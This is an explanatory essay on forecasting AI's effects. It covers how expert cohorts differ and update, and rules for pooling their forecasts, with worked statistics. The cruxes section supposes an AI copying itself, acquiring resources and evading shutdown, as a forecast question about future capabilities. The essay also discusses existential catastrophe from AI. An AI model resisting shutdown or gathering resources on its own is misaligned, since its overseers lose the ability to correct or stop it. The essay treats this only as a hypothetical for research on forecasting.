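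Some evidence on this should arrive in 2030. One of the tournament's next questions is about labor force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Once both questions close, researchers can check whether the people who did better on one also did better on the other.

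### Scoring the record by cohort

Nobody seems to have scored these records by age or career cohort. Levermore graded only the median answer, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of superforecasters, experts and the public, and Murphy and colleagues compared occupations. Epoch AI split its sample by how soon people expected high-level machine intelligence. About 60 of its 421 forecasters had more than five years' experience in AI, which would be enough for a rough first comparison by experience.

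The AI Impacts data could support a better one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) offers the full set of anonymized responses, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, has published open-source code for analyzing them, with the data included. If the public files still contain the questions about seniority, anyone could do the following:

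1. Have judges who can't see the forecasts decide which of the 39 tasks are now feasible.
2. Fit a curve to each respondent's three answers on a task and read off the probability for today.
3. Give each probability a Brier score, and subtract the average score of everyone who answered about that task. Each person saw only four tasks, picked at random, and some people drew harder ones.
4. Compare the results by years in the field and by the year people started a PhD, among respondents from the same region.

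Suppose one respondent in 2023 gave the open problem in mathematics a 10% chance of being solved within 5 years and 50% within 15, and another gave it 10% within 2 years and 50% within 6. Drawing straight lines between those points, starting from 0% in 2023, gives the first respondent a 6% chance within three years and the second 20%. If the problem is counted as solved by then, their Brier scores are 0.88 and 0.64. Both are very poor, but the second is clearly better.

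The choice of curve matters more for scoring individuals than for computing averages. Grace and colleagues used a type of curve that can't always pass through all three of a person's answers. Adamczewski found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski's more flexible curves, which match every answer exactly, would be safer for scoring individuals.

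Only part of the data can be used now. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their earliest forecasts can't be checked until about 2033. Time in the field was also available for only 208 of the 1,714 people who gave usable dates for high-level machine intelligence. The 2016 survey may be a better place to start. For 28 of its 32 tasks, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of success by 2026 or earlier, so those forecasts can now be graded a second time.

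The remaining problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that all the respondents were forecasting the same few years. Since 2023, AI has moved faster than most of them expected, at least in language, code and mathematics, so whichever cohort gave earlier dates for everything will score better, just as the tournament's experts did on AI. A fairer test would first shift each cohort's dates by a constant factor until the averages matched, then check which cohort better predicted the order in which AI would master the tasks. If newcomers still did better, they would have shown knowledge that veterans lacked. If their lead disappeared, it came from a general lean toward earlier dates, which the 2016 forecasts show can also reduce accuracy.

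## Do experts on either side change their minds?

AI's recent surprises have given forecasters plenty of reason to revise. The evidence suggests that individuals do revise, mostly by a little and mostly after AI does something new. Arguments have changed their forecasts much less. If enough forecasters revise, the cohorts' forecasts might converge, and nobody would have to choose between them. But a field's average opinion can also change because newcomers have different views, even if nobody already in the field changes their mind.

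### The same people, nine months apart

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers the cleanest test because the same people answered the same question twice. In summer 2025, panelists gave probabilities for how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the election forecaster Nate Silver. On that scale, credit cards are a 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is an 8 (the century), agriculture is a 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans is a 10. They answered again in April and May 2026.

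The Forecasting Research Institute's June post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. It also gives figures for the public.

| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
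| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

There were no newcomers to account for these changes. The gap between experts and superforecasters also fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because both groups moved up and the superforecasters moved further.

The changes are small. An expert could raise their expected level by 0.2 by moving 20 points of probability from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Of all participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. Some of these moves are probably noise, since people rarely give the same answer twice and it would be odd for one person in nine to become much less impressed with AI during those nine months. Noise mostly cancels out in an average, so the rise in the averages is better evidence of real revision than the 15% who rose by more than a point.

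More than a fifth of the original panel is missing from the comparison, and the people who dropped out may have changed their minds differently from those who stayed. The post doesn't compare career cohorts. The second survey closed in May 2026, so it can't show how people reacted to anything AI has done since.

### Predicting what the panel will say

Some of the panel's questions ask people to predict each other's opinions, which makes a change in the answers harder to interpret. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

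In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote could go with a 70% or a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, one panelist might be sure that progress will be fast enough for half the panel to choose "rapid", while another might think it equally likely that everyone or nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 50%.

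Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question, saying that a vote gives the institute something to score and reward, but agreed to clarify the results. By December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the panel.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. There was no option for near-stagnation. Murphy replied that "best match" covers anything slower and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

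The correction matters for tracking changes of mind, because a rise from 23% to 35% next year could mean that panelists expect faster progress, or only that they have noticed their colleagues becoming more bullish. The spring 2026 survey asked for the probability that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts' median answer of 80% is a genuine probability, because a majority either will agree or won't. But someone who expects the technology to arrive will still give a low number if they also expect their colleagues to keep raising the standard for what counts.

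### The jump between 2022 and 2023

The largest recorded shift in expert opinion about AI came between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues report that researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in fourteen months. Over the previous six years it had moved only from 2061 to 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so a period effect is the obvious explanation.

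The other possible explanation is that different people answered. AI Impacts drew a new sample each time, and in 2023 it added four publication venues to the original two. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at the original two, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

Turnover is an even weaker explanation. Most authors in the 2022 pool had joined since 2016, yet the forecast barely moved between those years. Far fewer people could have joined in the next fourteen months, when the forecast moved by thirteen years. If new cohorts were driving opinion, the bigger change should have come in the earlier period.

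The mix of countries can't explain the 13-year change either. Graduates from Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than everyone else, so even going from a sample with none of them to a sample with only them would move the date by just 11 years.

Researchers very probably changed their minds within about a year. The surveys can't show whether many moved a little or a few moved a lot. People who update their forecasts on a schedule tend to report smaller changes. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates from the team behind the AI Futures Model, which predicts when AI could replace a leading AI company's human programmers.

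Researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner, but they didn't come to think it more likely to end in disaster. Their median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. A surprise about capabilities can therefore bring people closer together on timing without narrowing their disagreement about consequences.

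### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could settle such a dispute. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

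In theory, experts who know each other's views shouldn't keep disagreeing. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior beliefs must hold the same probabilities if they all know each other's current probabilities and know that everyone knows them. Roughly, each person's probability is evidence for the others, so they keep adjusting until they learn nothing new from each other's probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that real people don't start from the same priors, as the proof assumes. It can also be hard for them to establish what everyone honestly thinks.

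The tournament's organizers offer a less flattering explanation, which is that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think when they won't face embarrassment over a wrong forecast for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated other people's long-range risk forecasts. The first pattern is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who thinks AI is safe until it becomes much more capable would forecast the same way. The overestimates are harder to explain without bias.

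### Eight weeks of closer argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough. The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which took place in April and May 2023.

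Eleven "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants debated online whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent in which both had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

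| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Average skeptic | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Average concerned participant | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they had changed because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so persuasion may not explain the whole shift. Some skeptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and the group's median rose while its average fell.

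Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a final survey, each side described its opponents' arguments in much the same way as the opponents did. The two groups also agreed more than you would expect from their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30%.

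The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Eighty hours of discussion did little to change either starting point, as Aumann's theorem would lead us to expect of people with different priors.

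Career cohorts might differ in a similar way, if people who trained during an AI winter expect slow change and people who trained during a boom expect fast change. The study didn't compare participants by age or training, so it is evidence about how argument works, not about cohorts. It had only 22 participants, and it was a hard test because the organizers had chosen them for how strongly they disagreed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations more generally. Roughly 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

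### What is a crux worth?

The project also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's forecasts of the risk by 2100. Participants and organizers suggested about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into 33 questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and four that took about an hour. For each question, people estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of the catastrophe if it did. Their forecast if it didn't happen can be calculated from these answers, because the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to their current one.

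Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her risk estimate will rise to 28%. If not, it will fall to 15.7%.

The value of the crux to Alice is how much she expects the answer to improve her forecast. The Brier score gives a simple version. Someone who believes a probability *p* expects a score of *p* × (1 − *p*), so Alice now expects 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. After learning the answer, she expects

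0.35 × (0.28 × 0.72) + 0.65 × (0.157 × 0.843) ≈ 0.1566

The improvement is about 0.0034. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would bring her score down to 0, an improvement of 0.16, so this crux provides about 2% of the possible improvement. The researchers used a logarithmic score instead, because it is more sensitive to a move from 0.1% to 0.2%. The result is also 2%, which was good for a crux by the project's standards.

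A question that is valuable to both sides may still not bring their views closer. In the invented example, suppose the crux is whether AI progress will be rapid, and that participation can't fall below 55% without rapid progress.

| What the groups disagree about | Gap if progress is rapid | Gap if it isn't | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Effects | 60 points | 0 points | 0.5 × 60 = 30 points |

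The gap today is 30 points. Resolving this crux will end the dispute if it is about capabilities, but if it is about effects, everyone will learn something and the expected gap won't shrink. *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), from METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes a pilot that used the same kind of conditional question to locate disagreements, with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters.

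The most useful crux that the collaboration found for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. One pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how much it would help. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds these abilities, the gap will grow to about 30 points, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it doesn't, the gap will shrink to 19.2 points. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR will find them, so the expected gap is

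0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That gap is one point smaller than today's, a reduction of about 5% on the researchers' logarithmic measure. Even ten unrelated cruxes that each removed 5% of the remaining gap would leave 60% of it.

Skeptics can't expect their own forecasts to rise much. Without contradicting themselves, someone at 0.1% can't see more than a 10% chance of soon being at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. More generally, people who expect new evidence to raise their forecast on average should raise it now. Experts can still expect the other side to change its mind, and those on both sides often do.

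Some widely debated questions turned out to be nearly worthless as cruxes. Whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person on either side. Whether AI would solve novel math problems by 2030 was not much more useful. The median skeptic gave that a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. AI systems have since solved several famous problems, though the question's exact criteria may be stricter. By the participants' own answers, AI meeting those criteria would leave the median skeptic at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, where they finished the project.

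Each side would learn most from whether people on its own side changed their minds. The most informative short-term question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates of extinction risk. For the concerned group, it was whether prominent researchers on AI alignment (making AI do what people intend) would halve theirs. The median skeptic wouldn't change their own estimate at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs.

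Such a change could even widen the gap. The participant called Riley put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, put it at practically zero either way and thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds. When their forecasts are combined as before, the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

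### Waiting for agreement

How long it makes sense to wait depends on what the dispute is about. Forecasters have changed their views on how soon AI will gain particular capabilities within a year, because events keep testing those forecasts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, five years after the date the experts expected. By spring 2026, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the median expert's date. The two studies had different experts, so this isn't a clean reversal, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress in capabilities than experts do.

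Disputes about distant consequences have barely moved. A gap between forecasts of participation in 2040 could come from disagreement about AI's capabilities or about its effects. A few years of AI progress may close most of the gap if experts disagree about capabilities. If they disagree about effects, there may be little useful evidence until companies have reorganized around AI and workers have found new jobs or failed to, and by then much of the time for acting on a forecast will have passed.

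Even if the experts came to agree, their forecasts would still be uncertain. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

Disagreement between cohorts can also disappear without anyone learning anything. Suppose nobody in the invented example ever changes their mind, and the 15 older experts gradually retire. The average forecast would rise from 32.5% to 40% and the disagreement would vanish, whether or not the older group was right. This would also happen too late to help, since the question closes in 2040 and someone who finished training in 2011 could easily still be working in 2045.

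## How should the forecasts of different cohorts be combined?

Anyone who needs a single number before the cohorts agree has to combine their forecasts. Researchers call this pooling when it follows a fixed rule. In the invented example, 45 experts who trained in 2012 or later gave a 40% chance that participation will fall below 55%, and 15 who trained earlier gave a 10% chance. Six common pooling rules give combined forecasts for this group ranging from 12% to 40%.

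| Rule | Arithmetic | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all sixty people | The 30th and 31st answers are both 40% | 40% |
| Average over people | (45 × 40% + 15 × 10%) / 60 | 32.5% |
| Average of the two cohorts | (40% + 10%) / 2 | 25% |
| Average reweighted to a field that is 60% senior | 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% | 22% |
| Average of the two cohorts' log-odds | (−0.405 − 2.197) / 2 = −1.301 | 21% |
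| The same, pushed away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 | 1.5 × −1.301 = −1.952 | 12% |

Which rule to use depends on what the experts know and how much of it they share.

### Averaging people

A few extreme forecasts have little effect on the median. The forecasting website Metaculus uses it to combine forecasts on yes-or-no questions. But when a panel splits into two camps, the median reflects only the larger one. Suppose the younger experts all say 40% and the older experts all say 10%. If the younger experts are the majority, the median is 40%, and it would stay there even if the older experts said 1% or 39%. With 29 younger experts and 31 older ones, the median would be 10%.

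The average over people uses every answer, so it suits a panel in which each extra reply adds the same amount of information. That is doubtful here. If the organizers had reached 450 younger experts instead of 45, the average would have risen to 39%, although the extra replies would only have repeated a number they already had.

Averaging does come with a guarantee. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out an identity that holds for any group and any outcome:

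squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

If participation falls below 55%, the sixty experts' average Brier score is 0.473. Their forecasts' average squared distance from the pooled forecast of 32.5% is 0.017, so the pooled forecast scores 0.473 − 0.017 = 0.456. If participation doesn't fall that far, the experts average 0.123 and the pooled forecast scores 0.106. Either way, the pooled forecast does better than the experts do on average. It never beats the better cohort on a single yes-or-no question, but nobody knows in advance which cohort that will be.

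### Averaging cohorts

Giving each cohort the same weight makes sense when its members share so much that additional forecasts from the same cohort add no information. The combined forecast then depends on how the analyst divides experts into cohorts. For example, splitting the younger experts into those who trained before and after 2018 makes three cohorts and raises the average from 25% to 30%.

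Reweighting is meant to correct for uneven response rates. Suppose 60% of the people in the field trained before 2012, but only 25% of the replies came from them. Each older expert's reply then counts 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4 times, and each younger expert's counts 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53 times. Karger and colleagues made a similar correction for their economists. Reweighting works if the older experts who replied think like the older experts who didn't.

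The correction also makes the result noisier, because a few people now carry much of the weight. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted replies that would be just as informative is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 60² / (45 × 0.53² + 15 × 2.4²) ≈ 36

so the sixty replies are worth about 36.

Reweighting estimates what the survey would show if everyone in the field answered. A government economist may want that estimate, but it differs from the chance that participation will fall. A field can be 60% senior because it hired few people after 2012, and that hiring history isn't evidence of how accurate its senior members are.

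### Averaging odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). A forecast of 50% has log-odds of 0, one of 40% has −0.405 and one of 10% has −2.197. Averaging the last two log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 21%.

On the log-odds scale, going from 10% to 1% is as big a step as going from 50% to 8%, so forecasts close to 0 or 100% have more influence than they do in a plain average. If the older group had said 0.1%, the plain average of the two cohorts would be 20% and the log-odds average would be 2.5%. Giving extreme forecasts this much influence is reasonable if people say 0.1% only when they have very strong evidence. It is risky for a question about 2040, because nobody has a record of making such extreme forecasts correctly over so long a period.

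Pushing the average away from 50%, or extremizing it, makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that would justify 70%. Together the clues justify 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, describes a rule that multiplies the average log-odds by √3 (about 1.73). On one set of test questions, this rule improved the Brier score from 0.1140, for the plain average of ten AI forecasts, to 0.1085.

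In the invented example, a factor of √3 gives 9.5%, which is lower than either cohort's forecast. That would be strange unless both cohorts had started near 50% and then found separate reasons to lower their forecasts. Participation has not been below 60% since the 1960s, so they more likely started low. The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who proposed the factor of √3, analyzed moving the average away from the forecasters' shared starting estimate, which need not be 50%. The table shows how much the starting estimate matters when the factor is 1.5.

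| Starting estimate | Cohorts' log-odds average, pushed away from it by 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 5% | 38% |

If the starting estimate was 5%, both cohorts have found reasons to raise it, and their reasons together justify a larger increase than either cohort's do alone. If it was 20%, one cohort raised it and the other lowered it, and the two changes nearly cancel. Extremizing without a defensible starting estimate is therefore guesswork.

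### How many opinions is a cohort worth?

The average over people treats the younger cohort as 45 opinions, and the average of cohorts treats it as one. The truth probably lies in between, and there is a formula for it. Suppose every forecaster's error has the same variance, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of the average of *n* forecasts is then

variance of one forecast × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

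Averaging this many independent forecasters would give the same variance:

effective number of opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. "Error" here has to mean the gap between someone's forecast and the best forecast that all the available evidence would support. Measuring error against the actual outcome would make even unrelated forecasters look alike, because the outcome is the same for everyone.

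With ρ = 0.3, the 45 younger experts count as 45 / 14.2 = 3.2 opinions and the 15 older ones as 15 / 5.2 = 2.9. Weighting the cohorts by these numbers gives

(3.2 × 40% + 2.9 × 10%) / 6.1 ≈ 26%

| Correlation within each cohort | The 45 count as | The 15 count as | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 15 | 32.5% |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.1 removes most of the younger cohort's advantage in numbers. No matter how many people join a group, its effective number of opinions never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 when ρ = 0.3. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler studied this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

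The table uses the same correlation for both cohorts, but the pooled forecast changes much more when the correlations differ. If the correlation is 0.5 among the 45 younger experts and 0.1 among the 15 older ones, the younger cohort counts as 2.0 independent opinions and the older as 6.3, and the pooled forecast falls to 17%. Swapping the two correlations raises it to 34%. It is therefore useful to find out which cohort's members depend more on the same papers, teachers and employers.

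An analyst can't estimate ρ from the forecasts alone. Everyone in each invented cohort gives the same answer, which could mean that they copied each other or that each of them separately read the evidence correctly. The analyst needs earlier questions with known answers to see whether members of a cohort tended to miss in the same direction. The calculation also treats the two cohorts' errors as unrelated. If both relied on the same mistaken population projection, no weighting of the two would remove the mistake.

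Asa Palley and Jack Soll propose a way to correct for shared information without using track records in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). Each person gives a forecast and also predicts the group's average forecast. People's predictions of the average lean on what everybody knows, while their own forecasts also reflect what only they know, so the gap between the two shows which way the private information points. If the average forecast is 32.5% and people on average expected it to be 30%, the private information seems to point upward, so the method adds the 2.5-point gap to the average forecast, giving 35%. The method requires one extra survey question, and it would work badly if the younger experts had no idea what the older ones thought.

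In practice, correlated errors greatly reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined models that forecast weekly infections. Averaging them brought a 34% improvement, compared with the 97% expected if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. Some of the shortfall came from bias, so it doesn't measure the effect of correlation alone.

### Weighting by track record

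Performance weighting gives forecasters weight according to their accuracy on questions whose answers are known. Suppose both cohorts had earlier answered three unrelated questions, the younger one saying 40% each time and the older one 10%, and two of the three events happened. The younger cohort's forecasts gave that result a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096, and the older cohort's gave it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Under Bayes' rule, an analyst who started with equal weights should now weight the cohorts in proportion to these numbers, or 91 to 9. The pooled forecast is

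0.91 × 40% + 0.09 × 10% ≈ 37%

Three questions are a very short record, though. The table shows what the same method would give for each possible result. The last column is the probability of that result if each event had a 25% chance, in which case both cohorts were off by 15 percentage points every time.

| Events that happened | Weight on the younger cohort | Pooled forecast | Probability if the true chance was 25% |
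|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 17% | 42% |
| One | 64% | 29% | 42% |
| Two | 91% | 37% | 14% |
| Three | 98% | 40% | 2% |

In that case neither cohort deserves more weight, and the simple average of 25% is right. Performance weighting would weight the cohorts by luck alone, usually giving 17% or 29%, and 37% or more about one time in six.

The result also overstates the evidence if the three questions are related, for example if one unusually good AI system settled two of them. If the three questions carry only as much information as one and a half unrelated ones, the likelihood ratio of 10.7 should be reduced to its square root, 3.3. The weights then become 77 to 23, and the pooled forecast is 33%. If they carry only as much information as one question, the pooled forecast is 31%.

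Another problem is that the calculation assumes either the younger or the older cohort's probabilities are right. When two events out of three happen, a forecaster who had said 67% each time would have done better than both cohorts, with a likelihood of 0.148. The record may be evidence that everyone's forecasts are too low.

### Cooke's classical model

The most established form of performance weighting is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for subjects with little data, such as the risk of a volcanic eruption. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes how it works:

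1. Experts answer "seed" questions about quantities that the analyst knows and they don't. For each, they usually give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value, so they think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first and a 5% chance that it is above the last.
2. The analyst counts how often the truth fell into each of the four ranges. With 20 seeds, a well-calibrated expert should have about 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
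3. An information score rewards experts whose ranges are narrow.
4. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with calibration scores below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seeds.

The scores can give experts very different weights. Suppose the truth falls into one expert's four ranges 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, and into another's 4, 6, 6 and 4 times. The truth is in the outer two ranges four times for the first expert and eight times for the second, and their calibration scores are 0.62 and 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 100 times the weight of the second.

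Related seeds make this contrast misleading, just as related questions did for the two cohorts. Seeds are often the same indicator in several regions or years, so one unusual event can make a good expert miss many of them. In three studies with such seeds, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 seeds above were equivalent to 12 independent ones, the first expert's advantage would fall from about 100 to 1 to about 13 to 1. When the correlation between seeds is at least 0.25, they can never be equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones, however many are asked.

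In the invented example, an analyst could use the model by asking the experts for 5%, 50% and 95% values for participation in 2040. The seeds might be recent employment figures for American states and industries, but a single recession could move all of them together. Seeds from AI benchmarks would mostly test whether the experts foresaw the pace of AI progress.

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Louis Goossens found that Cooke's model scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But they scored both methods with the model's own formula and on the same seed questions that had set its weights, which gave the model a large advantage.

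A fairer test, called cross-validation, uses some seeds to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke did this for 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of them, which would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. On the held-out seeds, the performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat worse calibrated than the equal-weighted ones but about twice as informative, and they had the better combined score. This is encouraging for someone who wants narrow ranges, but someone who mainly fears an overconfident answer has less reason to switch to performance weighting.

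Even this benefit is uncertain when there are few seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that ten seed questions are too few to determine whether experts are calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

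Elaborate weights have to be estimated, and errors in the estimates can outweigh the benefit of weighting. *Combining Expert Forecasts: Can Anything Beat the Simple Average?* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) tested many ways of weighting the professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank. Few beat the plain average for economic growth and unemployment, but more did for inflation. Small changes to the average also make little difference. In tests reported in *AIA Forecaster*, the mean of ten AI forecasts scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142. A single forecast scored 0.1182.

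Simple averages do badly when a panel includes many weak forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters, on a scale where 0 is a tie and negative numbers mean the humans did better. The team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, using a version of Cooke's weights. Equal averaging was competitive when all the AI models in the group were strong, but became fragile when the researchers added unreliable ones.

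Together, these results favor using track records to drop clearly bad forecasters and then averaging the rest with roughly equal weights. A less accurate forecaster can still improve the average, though. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the AI forecasting company Mantic, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five AI models, with at most three from any one model. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate by itself, but removing it from the best team worsened the score by about 1.7 points, more than removing any other member. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The test had only 113 questions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

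The older cohort in the invented example could be valuable for the same reason. Even if its members are slightly less accurate than the younger experts, they may be wrong about different things.

### AI systems as a third voice

AI systems now forecast well enough to be worth asking. In Wilson's results, which Metaculus published on December 1, 2026, professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from the summer, a gap that chance could easily explain. The lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

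Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that bots were in first, fourth and fifth place on August 20. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the contest.

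The evidence from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems on questions about the future, is similar. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison needed a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected to the comparison in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It cited superforecasters' comments that many of the questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment.

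All of these contests asked about events a few weeks or months away. Nobody has scored an AI system on a forecast fourteen years ahead. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, asked two AI systems for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring if the three reasoned separately, but it tells us much less if the AI systems had learned to approach such questions as human forecasters do.

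### Are AI forecasts independent of human ones?

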